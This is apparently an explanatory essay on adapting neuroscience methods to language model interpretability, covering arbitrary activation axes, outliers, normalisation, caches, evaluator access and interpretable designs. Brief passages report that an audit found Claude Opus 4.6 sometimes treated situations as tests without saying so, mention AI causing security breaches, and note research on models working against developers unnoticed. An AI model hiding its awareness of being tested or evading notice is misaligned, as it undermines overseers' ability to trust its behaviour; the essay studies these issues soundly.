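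Measures of uncertainty mainly address estimation error. A researcher can still measure the wrong quantity very precisely, and more data won't help them choose between two circuits that fit equally well. In that case, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits. For the two-pathway network, ablation alone would support the claim that either unit is enough, but not that the network computes its answer with $A$.

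## Which assumptions of neuroscience methods do current models break?

A neuroscience method can measure the wrong quantity very precisely if it relies on a fact about brains that doesn't hold for language models. In brain recordings, the location of each signal is roughly known, and firing rates can't be negative. A transformer's activations can be arranged in the same kind of table as neural recordings, but the columns have no physical location and many of the values are negative.

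### Units without neighbours

Neighbouring voxels tend to respond alike, so fMRI researchers smooth the data by averaging each voxel with those around it. For the same reason, they trust a cluster of active voxels more than the same number scattered over the brain.

The order of the neurons in a model's MLP layer is arbitrary. Reordering the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second in the same way shuffles the 8,192 neurons of a Pythia-1b layer without changing the model's predictions. Neurons 500 and 501 are therefore adjacent only in how the weights are stored. Averaging them mixes unrelated signals, and a run of consecutive active neurons is no more meaningful than the same number scattered through the layer.

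*Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo et al., 2024) contrasts the brain's sparse connections and specialised networks with a transformer's dense connections. A model does have some real locations, since each unit belongs to a layer and some also belong to an attention head or an expert. Within a layer, researchers can group units by their connections or by how their activity varies together. Some researchers build models whose units have spatial positions.

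### Arbitrary coordinates

In the residual stream, even the axes are arbitrary. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) writes out the reason. Let $h$ be the stream's vector, $W$ a matrix that reads it, and $Q$ a rotation. Then

$$(hQ)(Q^{\top}W) = hW$$

Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a component reads it with weights (1, 2), so it receives 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes every coordinate, making the stream (−4, 3) and the weights (−2, 1), but the component still receives 8 + 3 = 11.

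The only possible obstacle is normalisation, the rescaling step between the stream and the matrices that read it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root-mean-square size of its coordinates, and *ARO* (2026) points out that a rotation leaves this size unchanged. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which does depend on the axes, but one can multiply those numbers into the next matrix beforehand.

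Training may still favour some axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites the usual explanation, which is that Adam, a popular training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately and so treats the axes differently from the directions between them.

If the axes are arbitrary, a method that works on one copy of a model can fail on another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points. A sparse autoencoder from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing their average would. After a single rotation to align the two copies (Procrustes alignment), the autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations.

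de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found a small departure from this randomness. They gave 12 models 627 sentences and matched each unit of a target system to the model unit that correlated with it best. They measured the correlation on held-out sentences and repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the model's activations.

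| Target | Original axes | Random axes |
|---|---|---|
| Units of another model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Voxels in the language network, experiment 2 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Voxels in the language network, experiment 3 | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes did better than random rotations in every pair of models and, in both brain experiments, for all 12 models. But they did much worse than the best rotation the researchers found, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes partially canonical. This gives modest support for running a localizer on the residual stream. Its coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary, but random mixtures of them match another model's units nearly as well.

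The sign of a coordinate is also arbitrary, because flipping it throughout the model doesn't change any prediction, so "more active" has no fixed meaning. The localizer in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* takes absolute values before running its t-test, so a unit that averages −8 for grammatical sentences and −6 for ungrammatical ones counts as responding more to the grammatical ones. But the test then finds no difference for a unit at +3 in one condition and −3 in the other. MLP neurons avoid most of these problems, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

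### A few enormous values

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard definition of a *massive activation*: a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that values reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30–40 in Llama 3 8B and an OLMo model.

A single very large activation can dominate a comparison of two activation patterns. If two vectors of 2,048 coordinates share a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and each of their other coordinates is randomly 1 or −1, their cosine similarity is about 0.998. Without the large coordinate, it is about zero.

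While working on *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers found that averaging activations over all tokens gave a similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words, because one early token dominated the average. They fixed this by leaving out the first token. In two Gemma models studied in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), one huge coordinate made the directions for negation in different languages look much more alike, so the researchers set it to zero before comparing the directions.

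A single component with very high variance can also distort dimension counts. If 1,000 components have a variance of 1 and one more has a variance of 10,000, the participation ratio is about 1.2, compared with 1,000 without the large component. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in models with massive activations, one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance in the affected layers.

A t-test on each unit has the opposite weakness, because a rare spike can hide a smaller but consistent preference in the same unit. If a unit is zero for every stimulus except one sentence out of 240, $t$ is exactly 1 whether the spike is 10 or 10,000.

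Standardising units to equal variance or using ranks reduces these problems. Deleting the large coordinates can remove part of how the model works. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found that last-layer coordinates with extreme values on most inputs help models predict common words. It therefore makes sense to report similarities both with and without the large coordinates. It also makes sense to test the axes both ways, because a random rotation spreads a huge coordinate over all of them, and this alone could make the rotated axes match other systems less well.

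### Normalisation and the size of a dose

Neuroscientists who stimulate tissue try to keep the dose comparable between subjects. In language models, adding the same vector multiplied by the same number gives each model a different dose, because of normalisation. For example, RMSNorm rescales the activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) to the same vector, so the next block receives the same input from both. Adding (0, 5) before normalisation turns the first by about 18 degrees and the second by about 3.

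Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how this could mislead. They steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris and initially found that steering worked better in larger models, as if the ability emerged with size. But the added vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's length, with no clear relation to model size.

They then set the dose as a fraction $c$ of the stream's length:

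$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

They also chose the layer and the dose using some concepts and tested them on others. Steering still worked in every model, but the trend with model size was no longer significant. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate trend remains possible.

It is less clear that the units caused the original trend. When Wu and colleagues measured the effect relative to a control concept, the trend wasn't significant even with raw units and a fixed layer. They conclude that the trend appeared only when several poor choices were combined. They had five models and wide intervals, so they couldn't have separated the effects of those choices very well.

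Normalisation also complicates ablation. In the vector with one coordinate of 1,000, RMSNorm shrinks each of the other coordinates from 1 to about 0.045. Setting the large coordinate to zero removes this shrinkage, so all the others reach the next block 22 times larger. Ablating one unit therefore changes the input from every other unit. This could partly explain why zeroing outliers ruins a model's text, whatever those units represent. Mean ablation largely avoids the problem, as does keeping the scaling factor from the intact run.

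### Words and tokens

Psycholinguists measure one reading time or one brain response per word, but a model may process the word in pieces that have no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness".

Surprisal can be computed exactly for a word that spans several tokens, because the word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.9, the word has a probability of 0.0018 and a surprisal of 6.3, which is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. There is no such rule for combining activations. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, uses the activation of a text's last token by default and offers the average over tokens as an alternative. The last token is the only one whose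 activation can reflect all of the text. In fMRI, one scan covers several words, so activations must also be combined across words. *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) averages the activations that fall within each scan.

Tokenization can also create false differences between conditions. A made-up word usually splits into more tokens than a real one, so 12 non-words usually make a longer input than 12 real words. A localizer that reads the last token therefore compares different positions as well as different material. Matching the conditions by number of tokens would remove this confound.

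A unit that seems to represent a quantity may only detect certain tokens. Wu and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that respond most to numbers of a certain size, as some nerve cells do, and checked whether each neuron responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen". In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, these neurons' responses to digits and to words correlated at 0.59–0.70, compared with 0.30–0.51 for random neurons. This is evidence that the neurons track size, but part of their response depends on how the number is written.

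### What counts as the state of a deployed model?

A recording of enough of a brain at one moment contains most of the information that determines the brain's next response, but in a deployed language model, much of this information is outside the current activations.

Some of a model's information about earlier text is in the *cache*, where the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Llama 3.1 8B caches 65,536 numbers per token. After 10,000 tokens the cache contains about 655 million numbers, while the current token's residual stream has 131,072 across all layers. If a probe fails to find information at the current token, that doesn't show the model has lost it, because an attention head may retrieve it from the cache later. Ablating a unit halfway through a text also leaves the unit's earlier influence in the cache, so researchers need to say whether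 they recomputed the cache after an intervention.

In mixture-of-experts models, most neurons don't run on a given token. A neuron in an unused expert has no activation, which is different from an activation of zero. Suppose the router sends 90% of sentences and 10% of non-words to an expert. If the missing values are recorded as zeros, many of that expert's neurons will look selective for language, even if they respond equally to every input they process. The clustering experiment by inneratom-ai showed how much apparent selectivity such sorting can create. Researchers can analyse the router's choices separately and compare neurons only on tokens they processed, or run the unused experts to measure how their neurons would have responded.

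Numerical precision matters less than one might expect. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 8,000 are spaced 32 apart, so adding 10 to a coordinate of 8,000 changes nothing. Companies often compress models further, to 8 or 4 bits per parameter. Wu and colleagues compared the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a 32-billion-parameter model and found steering effects of 4.9 and 4.3, a difference well within the uncertainty. This comparison doesn't cover 4-bit compression, which they used for some of their larger models.

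A bigger change is that many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the experiment by Chun and colleagues, this made the model far more accurate. Once an intermediate result is in the text, removing it from the activations may have little effect, because the model can read it back in a later step. The text also varies between runs if the software samples each token at random, so the same question no longer produces the same internal states. To compare activations, researchers can supply the same reasoning text every time, or sample many texts and treat the variation as part of the result.

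Reading what a model writes isn't a substitute for recording its activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its text.

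| Method | Assumption | Mismatch | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and cluster tests | Neighbours respond alike | The order of units is arbitrary | Group units by activity or connections |
| Localizer | Single units matter, and higher means more active | Residual axes are largely arbitrary, and signs can flip | Use MLP neurons, or compare with rotated axes |
| RSA and dimension counts | Many units contribute | One or two can dominate | Standardise units and leave out the first token |
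| Stimulation | The same dose is comparable across subjects | The effect depends on the stream's length | Set the dose as a fraction of that length |
| Lesion | Other units' signals stay the same | Normalisation rescales them | Substitute the unit's usual value |
| Encoding model | One response per word | Several tokens per word | Use the word's last token |
| Selectivity test | Every unit receives every stimulus | The router skips most experts | Analyse routing separately |
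| Decoding at one moment | Current activity is the state | The cache and the written text hold part of it | Record earlier tokens, and fix the text |

### The cost of recording everything

Researchers can rarely store every activation. At two bytes each, the 131,072 layer output values of Llama 3.1 8B take about 262 gigabytes per million tokens. The model's 458,752 MLP neurons would add about 918 gigabytes. For a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the layer outputs alone would take about 2.6 petabytes.

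Researchers choose which activations to save based on their question. Saving them for only the last token of each of 480 localizer stimuli takes 126 megabytes, while saving one layer for a million tokens takes about 8 gigabytes. De Varda and colleagues compared models at four depths instead of every layer. Projects that describe neurons often save just the passages that activate each neuron most, which makes weak activations hard to study later.

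Researchers can also compute statistics during the run and discard the activations. A t-test needs only a count, a sum and a sum of squares for each unit and condition, which come to about 3 megabytes for all 131,072 units at four bytes per number. But researchers can't tell from these totals whether a large variance comes from a single spike, and they can't recover a median or a rank correlation. Storing a sample of raw activations alongside the totals would allow such checks.

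### Models that outsiders can't record

Published studies have mostly used small, open models. The largest of the 12 models that de Varda and colleagues tested has 3 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion, and Han and colleagues up to 123 billion. The first two studies included no mixture-of-experts models. The most widely used commercial models are closed, and their developers seldom publish their size or design.

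Researchers who lack the hardware for a large open model can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project that hosts such models on shared computers and lets users run code that reads or edits their activations. A closed model's public interface returns only text and sometimes token probabilities, so most findings about the internals of commercial models come from their developers. Anthropic released its activation-describing tools for several open models, so outsiders can test the method but can't check what Anthropic found with it in Claude Opus 4.6.

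In autumn 2026, two companies gave selected outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, reports that six researchers get company laptops and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. The audit of Opus 4.6 suggests that those teams have tools for reading activations. If so, METR should be able to use them too, although this is an inference rather than a stated term of the agreement.

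Giving an evaluator access also doesn't make the evidence public. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, which Syzov says include information about model architectures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That assessment concerned the speed of AI research, but the rule on architectures would apply directly to a study of internals. Readers can't judge a claim about selective units without knowing how the model routes tokens or normalises its activations.

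OpenAI's terms differ between evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will "analyze model internals", which must include activations or something computed from them. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Apollo gets selected models and training checkpoints, along with tools and computing power for its own tests. That could allow it to record activations, but its stated questions are whether models would work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

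Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists six weeks of access to a handful of models, their raw written reasoning, and transcripts of earlier runs, but not activations. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

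## Can models be built so that their structure is easier to measure?

Even with full access to a commercial model, an evaluator has to study a network that its builders didn't design to be measured. Researchers can instead build networks that satisfy more of the assumptions behind neuroscience methods. They have given units positions in space, divided a model into modules with assigned functions, removed most of its connections, and trained its activity towards a chosen pattern.

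### Units with neighbours

Smoothing and cluster tests don't work on an ordinary transformer because neighbouring units have nothing in common. A *topographic* model places its units on a grid, and training penalises it unless nearby units respond alike. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, built a small one in the style of GPT-2. The output of each attention and MLP layer has 784 numbers, which they arranged in a 28 × 28 square. The penalty for a layer is

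$$\text{SL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{corr}(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{d})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ lists how strongly each pair of units correlates over a batch of text, and $\mathbf{d}$ lists the inverse of each pair's distance on the grid. Take three units in a row. The inverse distance is 1 for each adjacent pair and 0.5 for the outer pair. If the adjacent pairs correlate at 0.8 and the outer pair at 0.2, the penalty is zero. Swapping the two values raises it to 1. Correlations of 0.08 and 0.02 would also give zero, so neighbours only have to be more alike than distant units, which is a weaker demand than being very alike.

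Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus 2.5 times the sum of the layers' penalties. Rathi and colleagues gave each layer a different random layout, because otherwise the network could satisfy the penalty by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer. The penalty makes the axes of a layer's output less arbitrary, since rotating the activations would usually destroy the match between the units' correlations and their distances.

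The researchers tested whether clusters formed by comparing responses to verbs and nouns and computing Moran's I, a measure of spatial clustering that runs from −1 to 1. A map from human fMRI scored 0.96, TopoLM 0.48, and a control model without the penalty 0.11. Smoothing the activations to imitate a scanner raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the control's to 0.60. Most of the control's 0.60 comes from the smoothing, so the unsmoothed scores are the fairer comparison.

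Training rewarded clustering, so some was bound to appear, but training didn't determine which words would cluster. Verbs and nouns separated clearly when they were concrete (0.80) and only weakly when they were abstract (0.23), which fits an earlier fMRI study of people. But the model's language units responded to lists of unconnected words at least as strongly as to sentences, whereas the human language network responds more strongly to sentences.

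The penalty raised TopoLM's prediction loss to 3.08, against 2.97 for the control, so it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on a typical prediction. It scored five points lower than the control on a grammar benchmark and three points higher on a set of language-understanding tasks. *Topoformer* (2025) instead gets spatial maps by allowing only local connections in parts of the attention mechanism.

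AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, added the penalty to a model that others had already trained. Their model, Topo-Omni, starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes video, sound and text, and puts all the layers on one continuous sheet. After each layer, a square matrix moves the activations onto the sheet, and its inverse moves them back. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 4,364 videos to reproduce the original model's captions while the spatial penalty, weighted by 20, rearranged the sheet.

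Localizers found patches on the sheet that were selective for faces, voices and sentences, among other things. The theory-of-mind patch was much less selective than the language patch, with a difference between conditions of 0.15 standard deviations compared with 1.39. When the researchers pushed 15% of the face-selective units towards their usual response to faces, the model reported a face in nearly every stimulus. Pushing the most selective 10% the other way cut face recognition to almost zero and left recognition of bodies, scenes and objects mostly intact. These results show the units influence what the model reports. They are weaker evidence that the model needs the units, because subtracting the face direction adds evidence against a face as well as removing evidence for one.

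Topo-Omni scored 43.8% on a multimodal benchmark, compared with 43.4% for the original model. The similar scores are unsurprising because a matrix followed by its inverse leaves the activations unchanged, so training can rearrange the units without changing what the network computes. A version without the spatial penalty matched human response profiles about as well, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that localizers allow similar interventions in ordinary models. The sheet adds a map on which it is meaningful for two units to be neighbours, but it doesn't explain what happens inside a patch.

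### Modules with assigned jobs

Han and colleagues found partly separate sets of neurons for different kinds of task in models not designed to have them. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) design this separation into the model. Their design, MiCRo, makes four copies of every layer of a pretrained model, including its attention heads. Each copy is called an expert and is named after the function of a brain network: language, logic, social reasoning, or world knowledge. (The world knowledge expert corresponds to the *default mode network*, which is active during rest, memory and imagination.) In each layer, a router sends each token to one expert.

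Training has three stages:

1. The experts train on 3,055 worked examples. GPT-4o has labelled each sentence of the reasoning with the expert that should handle it, and those labels determine the routing.
2. The experts stay fixed while the router trains on the same examples, learning to choose experts without the labels.
3. The whole model trains on 939,000 ordinary examples with no labels, so nothing stops the experts from drifting away from their assigned jobs.

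The experts mostly kept those roles. In a model based on Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic went mainly to the logic expert and social questions to the social expert. The router's tendency to choose the social expert also correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence was about mental states. Without being trained to do so, the model used the language expert for nearly all tokens in early layers and sent tokens to the other experts in later layers.

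AlKhamissi and colleagues then removed one expert at a time. Removing the logic expert substantially lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. Removing the language expert severely lowered scores on every benchmark. These results show that the labels are useful, though an expert that handles most of the tokens in a mathematics problem is likely to matter whatever it does with them. The routing also doesn't fully show which tokens an expert can use information from, because each expert computes its own keys and values for all earlier tokens, including those assigned to other experts.

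MiCRo's designers know which expert should do each job, so the model can be used to test localizers. The multiple-demand localizer correctly favoured the logic expert. The language localizer favoured the language expert in early layers but the world-knowledge expert in later ones, and the theory-of-mind localizer was worse at finding the social expert. Either the localizers miss their targets or the experts in later layers do something other than what their names suggest, and this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

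MiCRo performed as well as or better than a version with the same layout but no assigned specialties for its experts. Since each token uses only one expert per layer, the computation per token stays close to that of the original model, but the layers take up about four times as much memory. Each expert is also still an ordinary dense network, so tracing an arithmetic error to the logic expert narrows the search but leaves the usual problems of interpreting a transformer.

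### Fewer connections

Sparse models are meant to simplify the computation itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

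They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed every other part of the model at its average value. At equal prediction loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and one indicating whether it is single or double. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

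A circuit for nested lists allowed a better test. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding tokens to estimate how deeply the list is nested. An average over 100 tokens dilutes one bracket's signal ten times as much as an average over 10, so the model should lose track of the nesting in long lists. The model did lose track, even with the whole network running, and so did dense models of similar ability. This failure supports the account of the circuit, as the "@@" illusion supported the account of line breaks in Claude.

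Even a small circuit can misrepresent how a model works. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained similar models on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third. The replication then searched for a circuit that could perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with over 95% accuracy, even though the model had never learned this rule. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". With so many nodes to choose from, the search could apparently find a set whose side effects added up to the required answer.

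In another task, the model had to match a pronoun to the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the names differed in gender, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name worked equally well. Many of the resulting circuits used that shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% in those sentences. This is another case of non-identifiability, which sparse weights did not prevent. The replication replaced removed nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may be more faithful. The replication's criticism applies to the search for circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

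Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. In the OpenAI model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably. In a second pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity therefore helps considerably, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation that holds up.

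A model can also be built with a limit on how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the outputs of the eight most active are kept for each token. A language model given a short description of a neuron could distinguish active from silent examples 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. The dense model reached that loss with only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse model.

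Because people can read the model's neurons, researchers can use it to check other methods, much as they used the microprocessor to check neuroscience methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output and compared its directions with the vectors that the neurons write. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's vector and the closest learned direction was 0.47, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. The autoencoder recovered the neurons poorly even though it had the right number of features and the right sparsity, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71. If this carries over to ordinary models, researchers who want to know how a layer computes should prefer transcoders.

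### Training towards a pattern

In 2024, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva introduced *brain-tuning*. They fine-tuned speech models to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, which made the models better at predicting new recordings from language areas and at several other tasks. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* later trained models to predict brain recordings poorly, and they got worse at linguistic tasks. Training on brain data can therefore improve a model, but it's doubtful that it makes the model easier to measure. The training only requires a layer to contain information that predicts the scans, however that information is arranged. After brain-tuning, a high brain score also no longer shows that the model and the brain arrived at similar representations independently.

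Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used a shape from interpretability research as the target instead. Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "What month is four months after June?" partly by placing numbers on circles. On a circle with period $T$, the ideal position of the number $v$ is

$$u_v = \big(\cos(2\pi v/T),\; \sin(2\pi v/T)\big)$$

so 3 and 8 share a point when $T$ is 5. The model's real circles are untidy. Todd and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model that pulled the average activation for each number towards its ideal position. They never trained it on the answers.

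Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. A repeat of the experiment with line breaks used a helix like the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. The model's average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, although ordinary fine-tuning reduced it further, to 4.6.

Training on the circles made them tidier and improved the model's arithmetic, but most of the improvement came from changes outside the circles. When the researchers copied the tidied activations into the original model, replacing only the part that lay in the planes of the circles, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

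### Where else could the computation go?

This result supports the most serious objection to building legible models, that pushing one part of a model to look orderly may shift its computation to another part. An older example is SoLU, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022 as a replacement for the MLP's nonlinear function. SoLU reduces the activity of all but the most active neurons. This made more neurons easy to describe, but, as Korznikov and colleagues recount, the lower activity could hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them.

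The objection is weaker against hard limits than against penalties. A weight of exactly zero transmits no signal, and neither does a switched-off neuron. A spatial penalty or a target shape constrains only the quantity it measures, so the model can still compute in any way that keeps the penalty low. Even with hard limits, the remaining parts can be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that in more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A practical test, which Todd and colleagues ran, is to transfer or remove the legible part alone. If that part is responsible for the behaviour, this should account for the change in behaviour.

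### What legibility costs

| Design | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial penalty from the start (TopoLM) | About the size of GPT-2 small | Prediction loss of 3.08 instead of 2.97 |
| Spatial penalty added later (Topo-Omni) | 3 billion parameters | None detected on one benchmark |
| Assigned modules (MiCRo) | Built from a 3-billion-parameter model | About four times the memory for the layers |
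| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Sparse activations | Five layers, 256 numbers wide | Eight times the MLP width |
| Target shape | 8 billion parameters | Larger line-break errors than ordinary fine-tuning |

The designs that need little compute start from a finished model and mostly reveal where something happens. Training with sparse weights takes far more compute but comes closest to showing how it happens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) suggests that this trade-off isn't fixed. It made attention sparse in finished models of up to 7 billion parameters, cutting the connections to about 0.4% while keeping the original loss, and some task circuits then had a hundredth as many connections. However, the method doesn't directly simplify the MLPs. Cammarata's retrained image network is also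 encouraging, because its neurons became readable through changes that its designers had made to improve performance.

More size can also buy back some of the lost ability. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, prediction and legibility both improved. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss of 35 small models with

$$\mathcal{L} \approx 1.70\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

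where $M$ is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide ($8^{0.015/0.038}$) to keep the same loss. That is a modest price, but nobody knows whether the formula holds for models thousands of times larger, trained on more than children's stories.

### Who would pay for it?

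A company that can sell a dense model has little reason to spend 100 times as much on a sparse one of equal ability. Gao and colleagues say that their method will not produce leading models, and propose using sparse models to study dense ones. One plan is to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for mechanisms that also occur in larger dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, with learned *bridges* that translate activations between the two. In a first trial, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change across a bridge to a dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the other mark.

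Companies seem willing to pay to understand the models they already have. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. But Goodfire is best known for its work on reading ordinary networks, so OpenAI's interest is better evidence of demand for tools than for new model designs. Assigned modules may be the easiest design to justify commercially, because many large models already use experts and routers for efficiency. The developer would have to accept a router that divides the work by subject, even if that leaves some experts idle much of the time.

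The largest model in any of these studies has 8 billion parameters, while leading open models have hundreds of billions or more. AlKhamissi and colleagues list scaling MiCRo beyond 3 billion parameters as an open problem. There has been little sign of progress in a year on scaling models with sparse weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge, the same limit that Gao and colleagues had reported.
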